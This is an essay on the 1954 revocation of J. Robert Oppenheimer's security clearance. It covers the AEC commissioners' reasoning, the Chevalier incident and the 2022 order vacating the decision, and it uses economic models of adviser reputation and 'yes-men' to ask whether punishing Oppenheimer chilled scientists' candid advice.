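The commissioners also stated that neither they nor the Gray Board had attached importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate. The claim about the board is very hard to accept, because Gray and Morgan had made the hydrogen bomb one of their four grounds and had counted his lack of enthusiasm both before and after Truman's decision. The commissioners could reply that the board had criticised his conduct, not his opinions, but the difference is small when the conduct consists of failing to support a weapon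 warmly enough.

The AEC majority cited six examples as evidence of defects in Oppenheimer's character, and Smyth answered each one in his dissent.

| What the majority cited | What Smyth answered |
|---|---|
| In 1943 Oppenheimer told Colonel Pash "a fabrication of lies" about Chevalier. | It was inexcusable, but it was eleven years old and he had done nothing like it since. |
| In 1954 he denied having known, when he supported Rossi Lomanitz's return to the bomb project, that Lomanitz was a Communist who had revealed information. Recordings from 1943 showed that he had known. | He had made an understandable error of memory. His 1943 letter of support went to Colonel Lansdale, who already knew both facts. |
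| In 1943 he indicated that he did not know Rudy Lambert, a Communist Party official with whom he had lunched. | The charge depended on a garbled transcript. |
| In 1949 he wrote to a newspaper in terms that contradicted his closed testimony to Congress about Bernard Peters. | He was arguing that political views should not cost a scientist a teaching job, and he sent Congress a copy. |
| In 1949 he did not tell the AEC about Seaborg's letter on the hydrogen bomb. | He had nothing to gain by hiding a letter and then handing it over in his files. Seaborg raised no objection at the committee's next meeting. |
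| In 1950 he told the FBI he had not known that Joseph Weinberg was a Communist until it became public. In 1943 he had said that Weinberg was one. | This charge too depended on a garbled transcript. |

Smyth is convincing about Peters and Seaborg, and probably about Lomanitz. He is weaker on Lambert and Weinberg. In 1943 Oppenheimer asked Lansdale what Lambert looked like, but in 1954 he described Lambert to the board in detail. A poor transcript is unlikely to explain that discrepancy. The majority claimed that their catalogue "does not end with these six examples". Smyth, who had read the whole dossier, said there was no basis for suggesting that the files held further substantial evidence.

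### Four votes, several reasons

Thomas Murray thought the board, Nichols and his fellow commissioners had all missed the main issue. In his concurring opinion, he wrote the winning side's strongest defence of dissent. He thought Oppenheimer had been wrong about the bomb on technical and political grounds, and had no special authority on morality. But he thought a scientist has a right to voice moral doubts, and that the government may command a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm. "Lack of enthusiasm is not a justiciable matter," he wrote, meaning that no tribunal should judge it. He warned against bringing a "crime of opinion" into American law.

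Murray then reached a harsher conclusion than anyone else. He defined loyalty, for people with access to secrets, as obedience to the security rules, so it did not matter whether Oppenheimer's friendships had done any harm. He called Oppenheimer "disloyal" for repeatedly disregarding the rules on associations and misleading security officers. Few people use the word this way, and all three members of the Gray Board had just called Oppenheimer loyal. But Murray's opinion shows that someone could object strongly to punishing an adviser for his advice and still vote against Oppenheimer.

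Zuckert wrote that he voted on the combination of facts, and that no single one, including the lies of 1943, would have decided the case for him. He also defended including the hydrogen bomb in the charges, because people had alleged that Oppenheimer acted from improper motives and the allegation had to be investigated. The board had found no improper motives, and Zuckert agreed.

Campbell's reasoning is harder to follow. He called Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb irrelevant and said he had decided on other evidence. But he also saw his job as something like hearing an appeal, and thought he should honour the board's recommendation unless he found compelling reasons not to. One of the four grounds for that recommendation was the matter he considered irrelevant. He did not ask whether the recommendation could stand without that ground, as a judge on appeal normally would.

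### The Chevalier incident

The most serious point against Oppenheimer was what he had told the army about his friend Haakon Chevalier. The online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* uses the transcript to reconstruct what he said.

In January or February 1943 Chevalier and his wife came to dinner at the Oppenheimers' house in Berkeley. When the two men were alone in the kitchen, Chevalier mentioned George Eltenton, a chemical engineer at a Shell laboratory whom they both knew. Eltenton had said he could get technical information to the Soviets. In testimony printed by Time, Oppenheimer recalled answering that this was a terrible thing to do, and said he might also have called it treason. He said Chevalier agreed and the very brief conversation ended there.

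Oppenheimer did not mention Eltenton to any security officer until August. Colonel John Lansdale, who handled security for General Groves, had come to Los Alamos worried about spying in Berkeley and about a union there in which Eltenton was active. On 25 August Oppenheimer told an officer in Berkeley that Eltenton was worth watching. The next day he had to explain himself to Boris Pash, who secretly recorded the conversation.

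Oppenheimer gave Pash a much more alarming story than the one he later told. He told Pash that a man attached to the Soviet consulate could pass on information without danger of a leak and had experience with microfilm. He said an intermediary had approached three people on the atomic project, two at Los Alamos and one in Berkeley who was about to leave for the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Oppenheimer named Eltenton but would say only that the intermediary was "a member of the faculty". Peer de Silva, the head of security at Los Alamos, concluded that Oppenheimer was playing a key part in Soviet espionage.

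Groves was much calmer. On a long train journey Oppenheimer told him that he would give the name if ordered to, and Groves did not press him. On 12 September Lansdale tried again in Washington, also with a hidden recorder, and Oppenheimer again refused. Lansdale then went through a list of possible Communists and happened to ask about Chevalier. Oppenheimer replied that he knew him well and that he was "quite a Red", but did not reveal that Chevalier was the man Lansdale was looking for. When Lansdale asked for the name again, Oppenheimer said it would be "a low trick" to involve someone who was almost certainly innocent.

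By Smyth's account, Groves finally ordered Oppenheimer to give the name in December, and Oppenheimer named Chevalier. He testified in 1954 that he had also told Groves that Chevalier had approached only him. But army telegrams sent after he named Chevalier still refer to "three original attempts". Either Oppenheimer misremembered the conversation, or he had not corrected the story, or Groves did not pass the correction on. The telegrams went out under the name of Kenneth Nichols, then Groves's deputy, who signed the charges against Oppenheimer ten years later.

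In June 1946 the FBI questioned Chevalier and Eltenton separately but at the same time, and each described the approach. That September Oppenheimer told FBI agents that he had invented the three contacts and that Chevalier had spoken only to him. He told the Gray Board the same thing in 1954.

Near the end of the hearing, Gray raised a worse possibility, that the 1943 version was true and the later one false. He asked why Oppenheimer, if he had wanted to protect an innocent friend, would have invented a story that made the friend look like part of a conspiracy. Oppenheimer said that he had been trying to give the security officers a tip, without realising that "when you give a tip you must tell the whole story", and that once they asked for details, he had started on "a false pattern".

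The board did not adopt Gray's suggestion, but Nichols did. He noted that Oppenheimer had changed his account only after learning from Chevalier what Chevalier had told the FBI. The AEC majority left open whether Oppenheimer had lied in 1943 or to the board, but their opinion still damaged him because they wrote that the first would have been a crime and the second perjury.

Nichols's argument is weaker than it looks. He asked why anyone would tell a lie that incriminated himself and his friend, but the story Oppenheimer told Pash named neither of them. Oppenheimer left himself out by saying that the intermediary had approached three other people. He admitted at the hearing that he had been "somewhat reluctant to mention myself". Smyth added that Oppenheimer had told the board, before Robb produced the recording, that the Pash story was false.

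Witnesses differed about how much the lie itself mattered. John von Neumann, a mathematician, had opposed Oppenheimer on the hydrogen bomb and so had no policy reason to help him. When Robb gave him the facts in their worst form, von Neumann said that scientists in 1943 "were all little children" in matters of security, and that some took two months to adjust and others two years. He said he would view the lie as he would news of someone's adolescent escapade. This is generous to a man of 39 who was running a secret weapons laboratory, and who repeated the story to a second officer after more than two weeks to reconsider. It is more reasonable as a judgement about Oppenheimer in 1954, by which time he had told the FBI that the story was false.

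### Friends, family and the Party

Chevalier was one of Oppenheimer's many left-wing associates. Oppenheimer's wife, his brother and his brother's wife had all belonged to the Communist Party. Jean Tatlock, to whom he had twice considered himself engaged, had also belonged, and he described her membership as on and off in his answer to the charges. In June 1943, while directing Los Alamos, he went back to Berkeley and spent the night with her. According to the New York Review of Books, he had also brought his brother and several left-wing students into the early atomic work.

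Most of these ties had faded by the time of the hearing. Smyth found that after the war they amounted to a yearly evening with Oppenheimer's brother, a chance meeting with Lomanitz and Bohm on a street in Princeton, a visit from Peters, and some professional gatherings. Chevalier was the exception. In 1950 Oppenheimer wrote a letter that Chevalier used to apply for a passport, and had him to stay. In December 1953, Oppenheimer and his wife dined with the Chevaliers in Paris. The next day Chevalier took him to meet the writer André Malraux, who was by then a firm anti-Communist. Nothing about these visits suggests spying, but a consultant who had once lied to investigators to protect Chevalier might have foreseen how they would look.

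Oppenheimer always denied having been a party member, and the Gray Board found no evidence that he was one in the strict sense. Gregg Herken, the historian whose notes document the wiretaps, came to think that Oppenheimer had lied. Herken says on the website for his book *Brotherhood of the Bomb* that he was undecided when he published it in 2002 (Herken, 2023). He explains what changed his mind in a Time magazine essay, *Robert Oppenheimer Was a Communist and a Patriot* (Herken, 2024).

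The dispute concerns a "closed unit", a secret group of Berkeley professors attached to the Communist Party. Its members met every couple of weeks to discuss world events, and a Party official sometimes came to explain the current line. Chevalier claimed that he and Oppenheimer had both belonged until early 1942. *Was Oppenheimer a Communist?* (Herken, 2023) put online a July 1964 letter in which Chevalier warned Oppenheimer that he intended to say so in his memoirs. A Physics Today review of *Brotherhood of the Bomb* questioned how far to trust this claim, since Chevalier surely blamed Oppenheimer for ruining his life.

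After Herken's book came out, Gordon Griffiths's children sent in their late father's unpublished memoir. Griffiths had been a graduate student and the Communist Party's link with the unit from 1940, and he remembered Oppenheimer as a member. He described a meeting shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 at which Oppenheimer, with tears in his eyes, read out a speech by Stalin. Chevalier's former wife also wrote that Chevalier and Oppenheimer had joined a secret unit.

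Griffiths had no obvious grudge, so his account answers the reviewer's objection better than anything from the Chevalier household could. However, he was writing almost sixty years later. Whether Oppenheimer was a member also depends on what counts as membership in a group whose purpose was to keep its members' names out of the records. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks that Oppenheimer was probably closer to the Party than he ever admitted but does not seem to have been a card-carrying member. Herken is probably right that the unit existed and that Oppenheimer took part in it. If so, some of Oppenheimer's sworn denials were at best misleading.

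This would also help explain Oppenheimer's lies to Pash. Herken thinks he wanted to keep investigators away from Chevalier, who could have led them to the unit. Wellerstein thinks it more likely that he was protecting his brother. Neither explanation excuses the lies, but both make more sense than the one Oppenheimer gave the board, that he had been an idiot.

But the evidence suggests that Oppenheimer was not a spy. Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied out many Soviet intelligence files in the 1990s. He and the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr used them in *Spies* (2009) and concluded that Oppenheimer had been a Communist but never a Soviet agent. Herken agrees. Soviet officers considered Oppenheimer a secret Party member, tried repeatedly to recruit him, and were surprised when he did not respond. Intelligence services have little reason to invent failures in their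 own secret files, so this is better evidence than any testimonial. Borden's central accusation, that Oppenheimer was a Soviet agent, was false, though one suspicion behind it, that he had been a Communist, was probably correct.

### The case that it was his advice

Those who think Oppenheimer lost his clearance for his advice can point out that officials already knew about his past. Groves and Nichols knew about Chevalier in 1943. In 1946 Oppenheimer admitted to the FBI that he had lied to Pash, and in 1947 the AEC, with Strauss as a member, cleared him unanimously. If his past made him unfit, he had been unfit for more than ten years. Between 1947 and 1953 he made powerful enemies through his advice on the hydrogen bomb, air defence and secrecy.

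The majority answered that the hearing had produced "significant information" that the AEC had not known. This is partly true. Three of the majority's six examples concern things Oppenheimer did in 1949 or 1950, and his renewed contact with Chevalier also came after the clearance. No board had questioned him under oath before. But these were minor additions to an old file. The worst item, by the majority's own account, was the story he told Pash, and the only important thing the hearing added to it was how badly he explained it.

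The timing also supports this reading. Campbell dates the AEC's vote to 28 June, two days before Oppenheimer's contract ran out. Zuckert's reason for not letting the contract lapse was that other agencies would keep asking for Oppenheimer, which means that the AEC was acting to stop them from taking his advice.

Strauss's behaviour that autumn is also suggestive. As a trustee of the Institute for Advanced Study, he first tried behind the scenes to have Oppenheimer removed as its director. When that failed, he introduced the motion to re-elect him, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He may only have been giving in gracefully, but he had just signed an opinion that found Oppenheimer far below acceptable standards of trustworthiness.

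The treatment of other advisers is evidence that Oppenheimer's advice does not fully explain his removal. Conant, Fermi, Rabi and DuBridge had all opposed the hydrogen bomb in writing in October 1949, Fermi and Rabi in stronger terms than Oppenheimer. None of them lost a clearance over it, and none had a security file like his. When Rabi testified in 1954, he was chairman of the GAC, and DuBridge was chairman of the White House-level science committee that wanted Oppenheimer's help.

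The second is who cast the deciding votes. Campbell records that all five commissioners, Smyth included, voted on 10 December 1953 to start the procedure. Strauss needed at least three votes for the final decision, and he worried about Murray, Zuckert and Smyth, whom a Democratic president had appointed. According to Harold Green, he wanted the transcript published partly to get them to vote with him. Murray and Zuckert both did, and both wrote that the hydrogen bomb had nothing to do with their decisions. Officials do not always give their true reasons, but Murray defended dissent far more than he needed to, which would be odd if he only wanted to disguise a vote against a dissenter.

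### The case that it was his past

Barton Bernstein argued in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1990 that Oppenheimer had enjoyed special treatment for years. In his view, officials had overlooked things in Oppenheimer's record that would have cost a less important man his clearance, so in 1954 the AEC was in a sense applying to him the rules it had long applied to others.

Considerable evidence supports this. Groves overrode the security officers in 1943 and waited months before insisting on Chevalier's name. Lying to Pash was a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison, as Nichols pointed out, but nobody prosecuted Oppenheimer. When FBI agents asked him in 1946 about meetings he had attended before the war, he refused to answer and they did not press him. His brother and several of his students, who had not given the government unwelcome advice about bombs, lost their careers over similar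 politics.

But Oppenheimer's special treatment depended on officials continuing to give it. Groves protected him because he needed him, and by 1954 Nichols could argue that the AEC no longer needed him, partly because he had lost his "scientific objectivity" by spending his time on politics. So even the argument that Oppenheimer had become less useful included a complaint about his advice. Bernstein's point explains why Oppenheimer had so much standing to lose, but not why he lost it when he did. One could also argue that the government treated Oppenheimer sensibly before 1954 and treated the others too harshly.

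Alex Wellerstein separates the motive for the case from its merits. In the blog post *Oppenheimer: Vacated but not Vindicated*, Wellerstein (2022) calls the motivation "entirely a sham" and the proceeding "pure political character assassination". Yet he finds it very hard to say that Oppenheimer met the standards for a nuclear clearance in 1954. Oppenheimer had lied repeatedly to security officers. He had also spent a night with a former Communist while running the country's most secret laboratory, and told the board that this was consistent with good security. Wellerstein thinks there would be legitimate cause for concern if the director of a weapons laboratory today had family and friends in the Proud Boys, a far-right group.

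He seems right under the "clearly consistent" test in Eisenhower's order, because Oppenheimer's record was not clear. Smyth reached the opposite answer by asking a narrower question, whether Oppenheimer would give away secrets, and he had much better evidence on that question. Smyth wrote that the security system "is nothing to worship", since its purpose is to protect secrets and Oppenheimer had protected them. Wellerstein thinks a reasonable person could have held this view in 1954, but sees why it was in the minority.

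Calling the case "entirely a sham" goes too far, though the phrase describes Strauss's part in it fairly well. Eisenhower and the FBI took the risk seriously, and Borden appears to have believed every word of his letter. The case began with both political hostility and real fear, which makes it harder to condemn outright than if it had been only a plot.

Oppenheimer's advice better explains why people went after him, and his past better explains why they succeeded. Without the quarrels over weapons, he might well have remained a little-used consultant until his contract lapsed, though Eisenhower's order and McCarthy could still have put him at risk. If he had never lied or had Communist friends, Strauss would have had to dispute his views on weapons.

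### What the 2022 order decided

In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated, or officially cancelled, the AEC's 1954 decision. Oppenheimer had been dead for more than fifty years, so the order could not restore his access to classified information. Granholm (2022) said in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* that her department was responsible for correcting the historical record because it had inherited the AEC's records and functions.

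Granholm based the order on procedure. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and that the failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding". She expressly did not address the merits, and nobody at the department reheard the evidence about Chevalier or decided whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance in 1954. She did say that evidence of his loyalty had grown stronger over the years. But the Gray Board had also called him loyal, so her statement contradicts only Murray, who meant something unusual by loyalty.

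The order disappointed some of Oppenheimer's supporters and did not fully satisfy the historians. Wellerstein says it overturned the judgement on a technicality, and he doubts that Oppenheimer would have been content with it. He also sees a drawback in the reasoning, because if the only fault was breaking the rules, the same result would have been acceptable had the AEC followed them. He thinks the AEC probably would have reached the same result anyway. But he understands the department's caution, since it still grants clearances and could not easily say that lying to security officers does not matter.

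In a comment on Wellerstein's post, Will Thomas wrote that Wellerstein had made too much of bureaucratic caution. The order mentions that almost half the Senate and every living former director of Los Alamos had asked for a review, and it refers to the political motives behind the case. Thomas read it partly as a response to more recent political interference in government agencies. That makes the order more than a technicality, but the reference to motive does not settle the merits, because a decision made from a bad motive can still have sufficient grounds.

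### How an old fault becomes a pretext

Strauss's pretext for removing Oppenheimer was true, which made it harder to recognise than a false accusation. Oppenheimer had lied to Pash and admitted it under oath, so his lawyers could only argue about how much the lie should count. Officials without a grudge against him could then vote in good conscience to remove him, as Zuckert and Murray apparently did. Seventy years later, the same lie made it difficult for the Department of Energy to say that he had deserved his clearance.

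The age of the fault also helped the case against Oppenheimer. Officials had overlooked it since 1943, but their decisions did not bind their successors, so each new group could decide again whether it mattered.

Governments should not ignore old faults, because some are serious and a rule against reopening them would mostly help people who had hidden something well. But checking whether an accusation is true will not show whether it is a pretext. More useful questions are who raised the matter again, what that person had done about it before, and how the agency treats people with similar records whose advice it likes. In Oppenheimer's case, the first two answers are damning for Strauss, who had voted to clear him in 1947. The third is less helpful to the defence, because the government was ruining obscure physicists with similar records at the same time. An adviser with such a record can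 keep working only as long as the people he advises choose to overlook it, and he may have to contradict those same people.

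## Why does punishing one adviser change what others say?

Most of the physicists who advised the government in 1954 had never lied to a security officer, as Oppenheimer had. But they could see, before the AEC voted, that the Gray Board had also counted his advice against him. On 12 June the Council of the American Physical Society warned that an adviser who fears officials will hold his recommendations against him once they become unpopular may give advice that is "politically safe rather than technically valid". The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the passage in its newsletter.

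The Council had drafted two statements in advance, one in case the AEC dismissed the charges and one in case it revoked the clearance, according to Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026). The American Physical Society draft for a dismissal contains the same warning, so the Council apparently thought the charge itself did harm, whatever the verdict. Anyone who has watched a colleague spend six months defending his advice has a reason to be careful, even if he wins.

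In that draft, the adviser fears a challenge to his "loyalty and integrity", while in the published statement he fears only for his "potential utility to the Government". The difference is probably because the Gray Board had found Oppenheimer loyal by then. The published wording also covers many more people, since few advisers expected to be called traitors but many could imagine that the government would stop asking for their opinion.

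The Federation's University of Illinois chapter worried about physicists' friendships as well as their advice. The board had relied partly on Oppenheimer's associations, so the chapter thought many physicists might soon be accused of associating with him.

These were predictions by people with a stake in the matter. The Council did not explain why a patriotic adviser would give way to the temptation, or how much the government would lose if some did. Economists have since worked on both questions.

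### What an official loses

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose half of all proposed weapons projects are sound, and a candid adviser judges a project correctly 90% of the time. Officials like new projects, so "yes" is the safe answer. Now suppose half the advisers become frightened and turn every "no" into a "yes".

| Out of 1,000 projects | All advisers candid | Half always say yes |
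|---|---|---|
| Advisers say yes | 500 | 750 |
| Sound projects among these | 450 | 475 |
| Chance that an endorsed project is sound | 90% | 63% |
| Advisers say no | 500 | 250 |
| Chance that a rejected project is unsound | 90% | 90% |

A "no" is as reliable as before, because only candid advisers say it, but officials hear it in 25% of cases instead of 50%. The greater harm is that a "yes" becomes less reliable, as the number of unsound projects that advisers endorse rises from 50 to 275. An official who wants at least a 70% chance of success before spending the money could previously act on an endorsement, but now cannot.

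That assumes the official knows how many of his advisers are frightened. If he doesn't, he will keep treating an endorsement as 90% reliable and build a lot of bad weapons. He can't detect the problem from the endorsements, because a frightened "yes" looks the same as an honest one.

### Why an honest adviser might shade the truth

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that an adviser may hold back honest advice without being cowardly or ambitious. The adviser in his model wants exactly what the official wants and cares only about good decisions now and in the future.

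The model has two rounds. In each, the right answer to a question is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser receives a private signal that is correct with probability γ, between one half and one. The official thinks there is a probability λ that the adviser is "good", meaning that the adviser shares the official's aims. A "bad" adviser wants the official to lean towards 1 whatever the evidence. The adviser reports 0 or 1. The official acts on the report, learns the right answer, revises λ, and then consults the same adviser on a new question.

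One of Morris's examples is a Cold War analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but does not want to seem soft on communism. We can apply the model to 1949 by letting 1 mean "do not build the hydrogen bomb" and letting the bad adviser be someone who would say so out of sympathy for the Soviet Union.

The last round is the simplest. Nobody has a reputation left to protect, so a good adviser tells the truth and a bad one always says 1. An official who hears 1 should therefore believe it with probability

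(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

This rises with λ, so the official gives more weight to advisers he trusts. When λ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, it is 63%. This matches the figure in the table because an adviser who always gives the same answer does the same damage whether he is biased or afraid.

A good adviser therefore has an unselfish reason to protect her reputation, λ, in the first round, because the official will then listen to her in the second. But bad advisers say 1 more often than good ones do, so saying 1 always lowers an adviser's reputation, even if 1 turns out to be right.

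Suppose the official is 80% sure that an adviser is good, good advisers are right 90% of the time, and a bad adviser, meaning a Soviet sympathiser, would always oppose the bomb. If she opposes it and events prove her wrong, his confidence in her falls to 29%. If she opposes it and events prove her right, his confidence still falls slightly, to 78%, because a sympathiser would have given the same advice. If she supports the bomb, he becomes certain that she is good, whatever happens.

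William Borden had read Oppenheimer's advice in roughly this way, though he greatly overestimated what he could learn from it.

A good adviser who believes the bomb is a mistake has to choose between a better decision now and more influence later. If later decisions matter enough to her, she will sometimes call the bomb a good idea. Morris also proved the stronger result that, if later decisions matter enough, the official learns nothing from the first round of advice and cannot tell the good advisers from the bad. Good advisers avoid calling the bomb a mistake. Bad advisers then have less reason to call it one too, because they would lose more trust and the official would not believe them anyway.

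Nobody in this model loses a job or a clearance, but Morris points out that his first-round results do not depend on why the adviser values her reputation. He mentions pay, rehiring and political ambition as other possible reasons, and the threat of punishment can be another. Before 1954, an adviser who looked suspect might have expected officials to take her less seriously. After the hearing, she could also fear losing access to the whole field, which made the same small loss of trust more dangerous.

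Punishment can also change what an official infers about an adviser who dissents. Morris takes this argument from the economist Glenn Loury. If a community shuns people who say a certain thing, members who value their standing will stop saying it. People who never shared the community's values will then make up a larger share of those who still say it, so listeners will have more reason to suspect anyone who does. Punishing one dissenting adviser therefore makes the next one look guiltier, even to officials who reason perfectly well.

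In the model, complete silence is certain only when the present question is minor compared with the adviser's stake in the future. A conscientious adviser might therefore keep quiet about a reactor schedule and still speak up about the hydrogen bomb. But the larger the penalty, the more important a question has to be before candour is worth the risk.

Morris finds that scrutinising advisers also has two benefits. Biased advisers give less biased advice when they know someone is judging them, and officials learn something about whom to trust. Either benefit can outweigh the lost candour under some conditions. A defender of the AEC could fairly say that Klaus Fuchs's espionage had shown the danger of trusting too easily. But the AEC already had eleven years of surveillance of Oppenheimer and the record of his other advice, so treating his lack of enthusiasm as a security matter probably taught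 it little more.

### Yes-men who are not afraid

Advisers may also conform when nobody doubts their loyalty. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) traces this to an employer's attempt to make people work hard. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the basic model in simple notation. A boss wants to know a number X. A worker can obtain an estimate S, which gets more accurate the harder he works, and the boss has a rougher estimate, B. If nobody will ever learn X, the boss can judge the worker's effort only by how close S comes to B. A worker who has some idea of B then does better by moving his report towards it, and may put his effort into guessing B instead of finding X.

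Prendergast concludes that an employer may do better to give up such incentives and accept less effort in return for more honesty. The pressure to conform is also likely to make decisions more centralised, presumably because a boss gains little by delegating to people who repeat her opinion.

According to the blog post, the model is unrealistic because its boss should hide his own view, B, until the worker has reported, while real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain. The post suggests they do this because they have bosses of their own, who may think less of a manager whose staff disagree with him. This explanation fits government fairly well. Truman publicly announced his decision on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, so every adviser knew B from then on, and the AEC's commissioners had to answer to the White House and to Congress.

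Economists disagree about how hard the problem is to fix. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can get a worker both to make the effort and to report honestly. If so, yes-men result from badly designed rewards. But GAC members stood to lose mostly access and influence, which the government controlled through a security test, not a contract.

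Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, argued that the real problem with yes-men is in government, because a firm that relies on them loses money and may go bankrupt. This is too sweeping, since governments can also sometimes find out quickly whether advice was right. The 1952 test, for example, settled whether a hydrogen bomb would work. Strategic advice is harder to test. People still argue about whether the country would have been safe without the bomb, and an official who cannot check such advice against events may well check it against his own opinion.

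### What secrecy adds

Morris assumes that the adviser in his model has "soft" information, an expert judgement she cannot prove. If she could show afterwards what evidence she had, her concern for her reputation would become a reason to tell the truth. Secrecy prevents her from proving her judgement outside the government even when she has solid evidence, because the people whose good opinion might protect her cannot see the calculations. Cleared officials can still check them if they want to.

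Secrecy also makes it hard for colleagues to tell why someone was punished. A scientist deciding whether to object to a project has to weigh the good his objection might do against what he would lose if officials turned on him, multiplied by the chance that they would. The Oppenheimer case showed everyone how large that loss could be, but gave them much less information about how likely it was.

The Gray Board had objected to Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm, while the AEC had cited his friends and doubts about his truthfulness. Outsiders could not read the FBI file or the classified testimony to judge between these explanations. A cautious scientist who could not tell which was true would try to be safe on both counts, and would withhold some honest disagreement that might not have harmed him.

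Rabi and DuBridge had also opposed the hydrogen bomb and were still advising the government, so their colleagues could reasonably conclude that dissent was dangerous mainly for people with something damaging in their past. That should have reassured some of them. But scientists could not check their own FBI files for such material, and if the Illinois chapter was right, merely knowing Oppenheimer might put them at risk.

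The boldest advisers may respond by leaving, or by never applying for a clearance. In the same illustration, suppose half of the candid advisers resign and nobody replaces them. Only a third of those who remain are candid, and the chance that an endorsed project is sound drops from 63% to 58%, although no one else has changed his behaviour. Losing advisers may also do longer-lasting damage than frightening them. A frightened adviser can speak candidly again once the danger passes, but a physicist who has built a career in unclassified research has less reason to come back.

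### When advisers should keep talking

If this account is right, a professor with a secure job should be much less affected than other advisers. His L is smaller because losing a consultancy would not cost him his salary. Rabi could tell the Gray Board what he thought of it and go back to Columbia. But a safe income removes only part of the problem. Morris's adviser has no money at stake, and she shades the truth so that she will be heard next time, which tenure does not guarantee. Oppenheimer kept his post at Princeton and still lost his influence on weapons policy.

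Advice from a group should be harder to punish, because an official cannot easily treat a report signed by eight people as evidence that one of them is disloyal, or remove all eight. But the GAC's joint report did not protect its chairman, because his security file set him apart from the other signers.

It may help to ask more than one expert. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) presents a model in which a decision maker consults two speakers and the genuine expert reliably tells the truth. But the decision maker in that model is trying to tell experts from quacks, and a test of competence may not help much when the worry is about a brilliant physicist's loyalty.

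Officials can also reward advisers for being right. Morris leaves this out of his model and says that an official who could commit to such rewards generally would. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), raising the reward for success changes how often experts propose risky options. Such rewards work best for advice that officials follow. If an adviser opposes a weapon and officials build it anyway, the fact that it works does not show that building it was wise. But if they take her advice and do not build it, they may never find out what it would have done.

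What advisers say also depends on which biases officials suspect. In the simplest version of Morris's model, an honest adviser can tell the truth if officials worry equally about bias on both sides, because neither answer makes her look unreliable. When a wider range of answers is possible, advisers instead move towards the middle. In 1954 officials mostly suspected bias on one side. Investigators asked whether sympathy for Communism had led Oppenheimer to oppose the hydrogen bomb, but the AEC did not threaten Teller's clearance on the grounds that enthusiasm for his own idea might have coloured his advice.

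Finally, some people like telling the truth even when nobody believes them, and Morris accepts that such advisers would be harder to silence. Others may enjoy disagreeing. Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* describes people who defy instructions to look able, which can work because only they know how good their information is. Physicists have often admired colleagues who proved the authorities wrong, so this motive might have offset some of the fear. It would not fully restore the value of their advice, because an official would have to wonder whether a "no" was partly for show.

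## Did scientists give less unwelcome advice after 1954?

Economists can explain why punishing one adviser might make others more guarded, but their models cannot show that American scientists became more guarded after 1954. There is good evidence of how angry the scientists were, some evidence about whether they left their jobs, and much less about whether they softened their advice. This is because most advice on weapons was secret, and an adviser who decides not to raise an objection usually leaves no record of it.

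### The protests of June 1954

Fred Ribe was a physicist at Los Alamos, three years out of his doctorate. On 7 June 1954, eleven days after the Gray Board voted against Oppenheimer, he wrote a one-page protest to Eisenhower and the AEC and sent copies to nearly 3,000 mail stops around the laboratory. Jaeggli (2022), in *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*, reports that 282 people signed within a day and 494 in the end, including more than 80% of the Theoretical Division. The Federation of American Scientists had counted 492 names by 23 June and said they made up more than half of the laboratory's scientific staff.

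The signers accepted that the government could choose its own consultants, but objected to its using the security system to get rid of a loyal consultant it no longer wanted. They also predicted that the decision would make it "increasingly difficult to obtain adequate scientific talent in our defense laboratories", which can be checked against later events.

Scientists elsewhere protested too.

| Date | Who signed | Number | Sent to |
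|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Physics and mathematics professors, University of Washington | 14 | Eisenhower |
| 6 June | Advisers and officers of the Federation of American Scientists | 10 | Eisenhower |
| From 7 June | Los Alamos staff | 494 | Eisenhower, the AEC and Congress's atomic energy committee |
| 16 June | Scientists at Washington University, St Louis | 12 | *New York Times* |
| 19 June | Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago | 214 | The AEC |

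Vannevar Bush wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* of 13 June that stifling opinions could ruin any effort by free people, but "can wreck science more rapidly and more completely". Two days later the AEC released the hearing transcript, which showed that Bush had told the Gray Board it was pillorying a man for his opinions.

The case did not frighten scientists into immediate silence. Half the scientists at a laboratory that depended entirely on the AEC signed a complaint about the AEC. Among the signers, Harold Agnew later became the laboratory's director, and Ribe rose to lead its research on controlled fusion.

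But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than telling an official, alone, that a weapon he favours is a mistake, because the AEC could hardly dismiss half of Los Alamos. Even so, fear of retribution reportedly kept some people there from signing. Wellerstein tells of a friend, Ed Friedman, who tried to organise a protest as an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1954. His professors told him to keep his head down if he wanted to avoid political trouble. This is one man's memory many years later, and he was planning a protest, not advising anyone, but it suggests that some senior scientists thought the danger was real.

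The petitions are more useful as evidence of what scientists thought the case was about. A physicist who believed that Oppenheimer had lost his clearance for lying to security officers would have had no new reason to worry about giving honest advice. The columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop reported on 16 June that scientists did not much care whether the charges were true, because they thought them irrelevant to security. Hundreds of people at Los Alamos had also signed a statement calling Oppenheimer an "unwanted consultant". So a large part of the profession had concluded that he lost his clearance because of his advice. Whether or not that was fair to the AEC, it was the conclusion most likely to make scientists cautious.

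### What Strauss said in public and in private

Strauss wrote to reassure Ribe and his colleagues, telling them that no government scientist should "slant his advice" for fear that it would be unpopular, and that the AEC certainly did not want "yes men". A New Mexico newspaper reported in July that scientists found the letter "less than candid". Strauss then visited Los Alamos, where scientists angrily told him that the hearing had created a "very grave morale problem". According to Jaeggli, the local press called the visit "Operation Butter-Up", and in local stories Strauss met the anger with flattery and charm.

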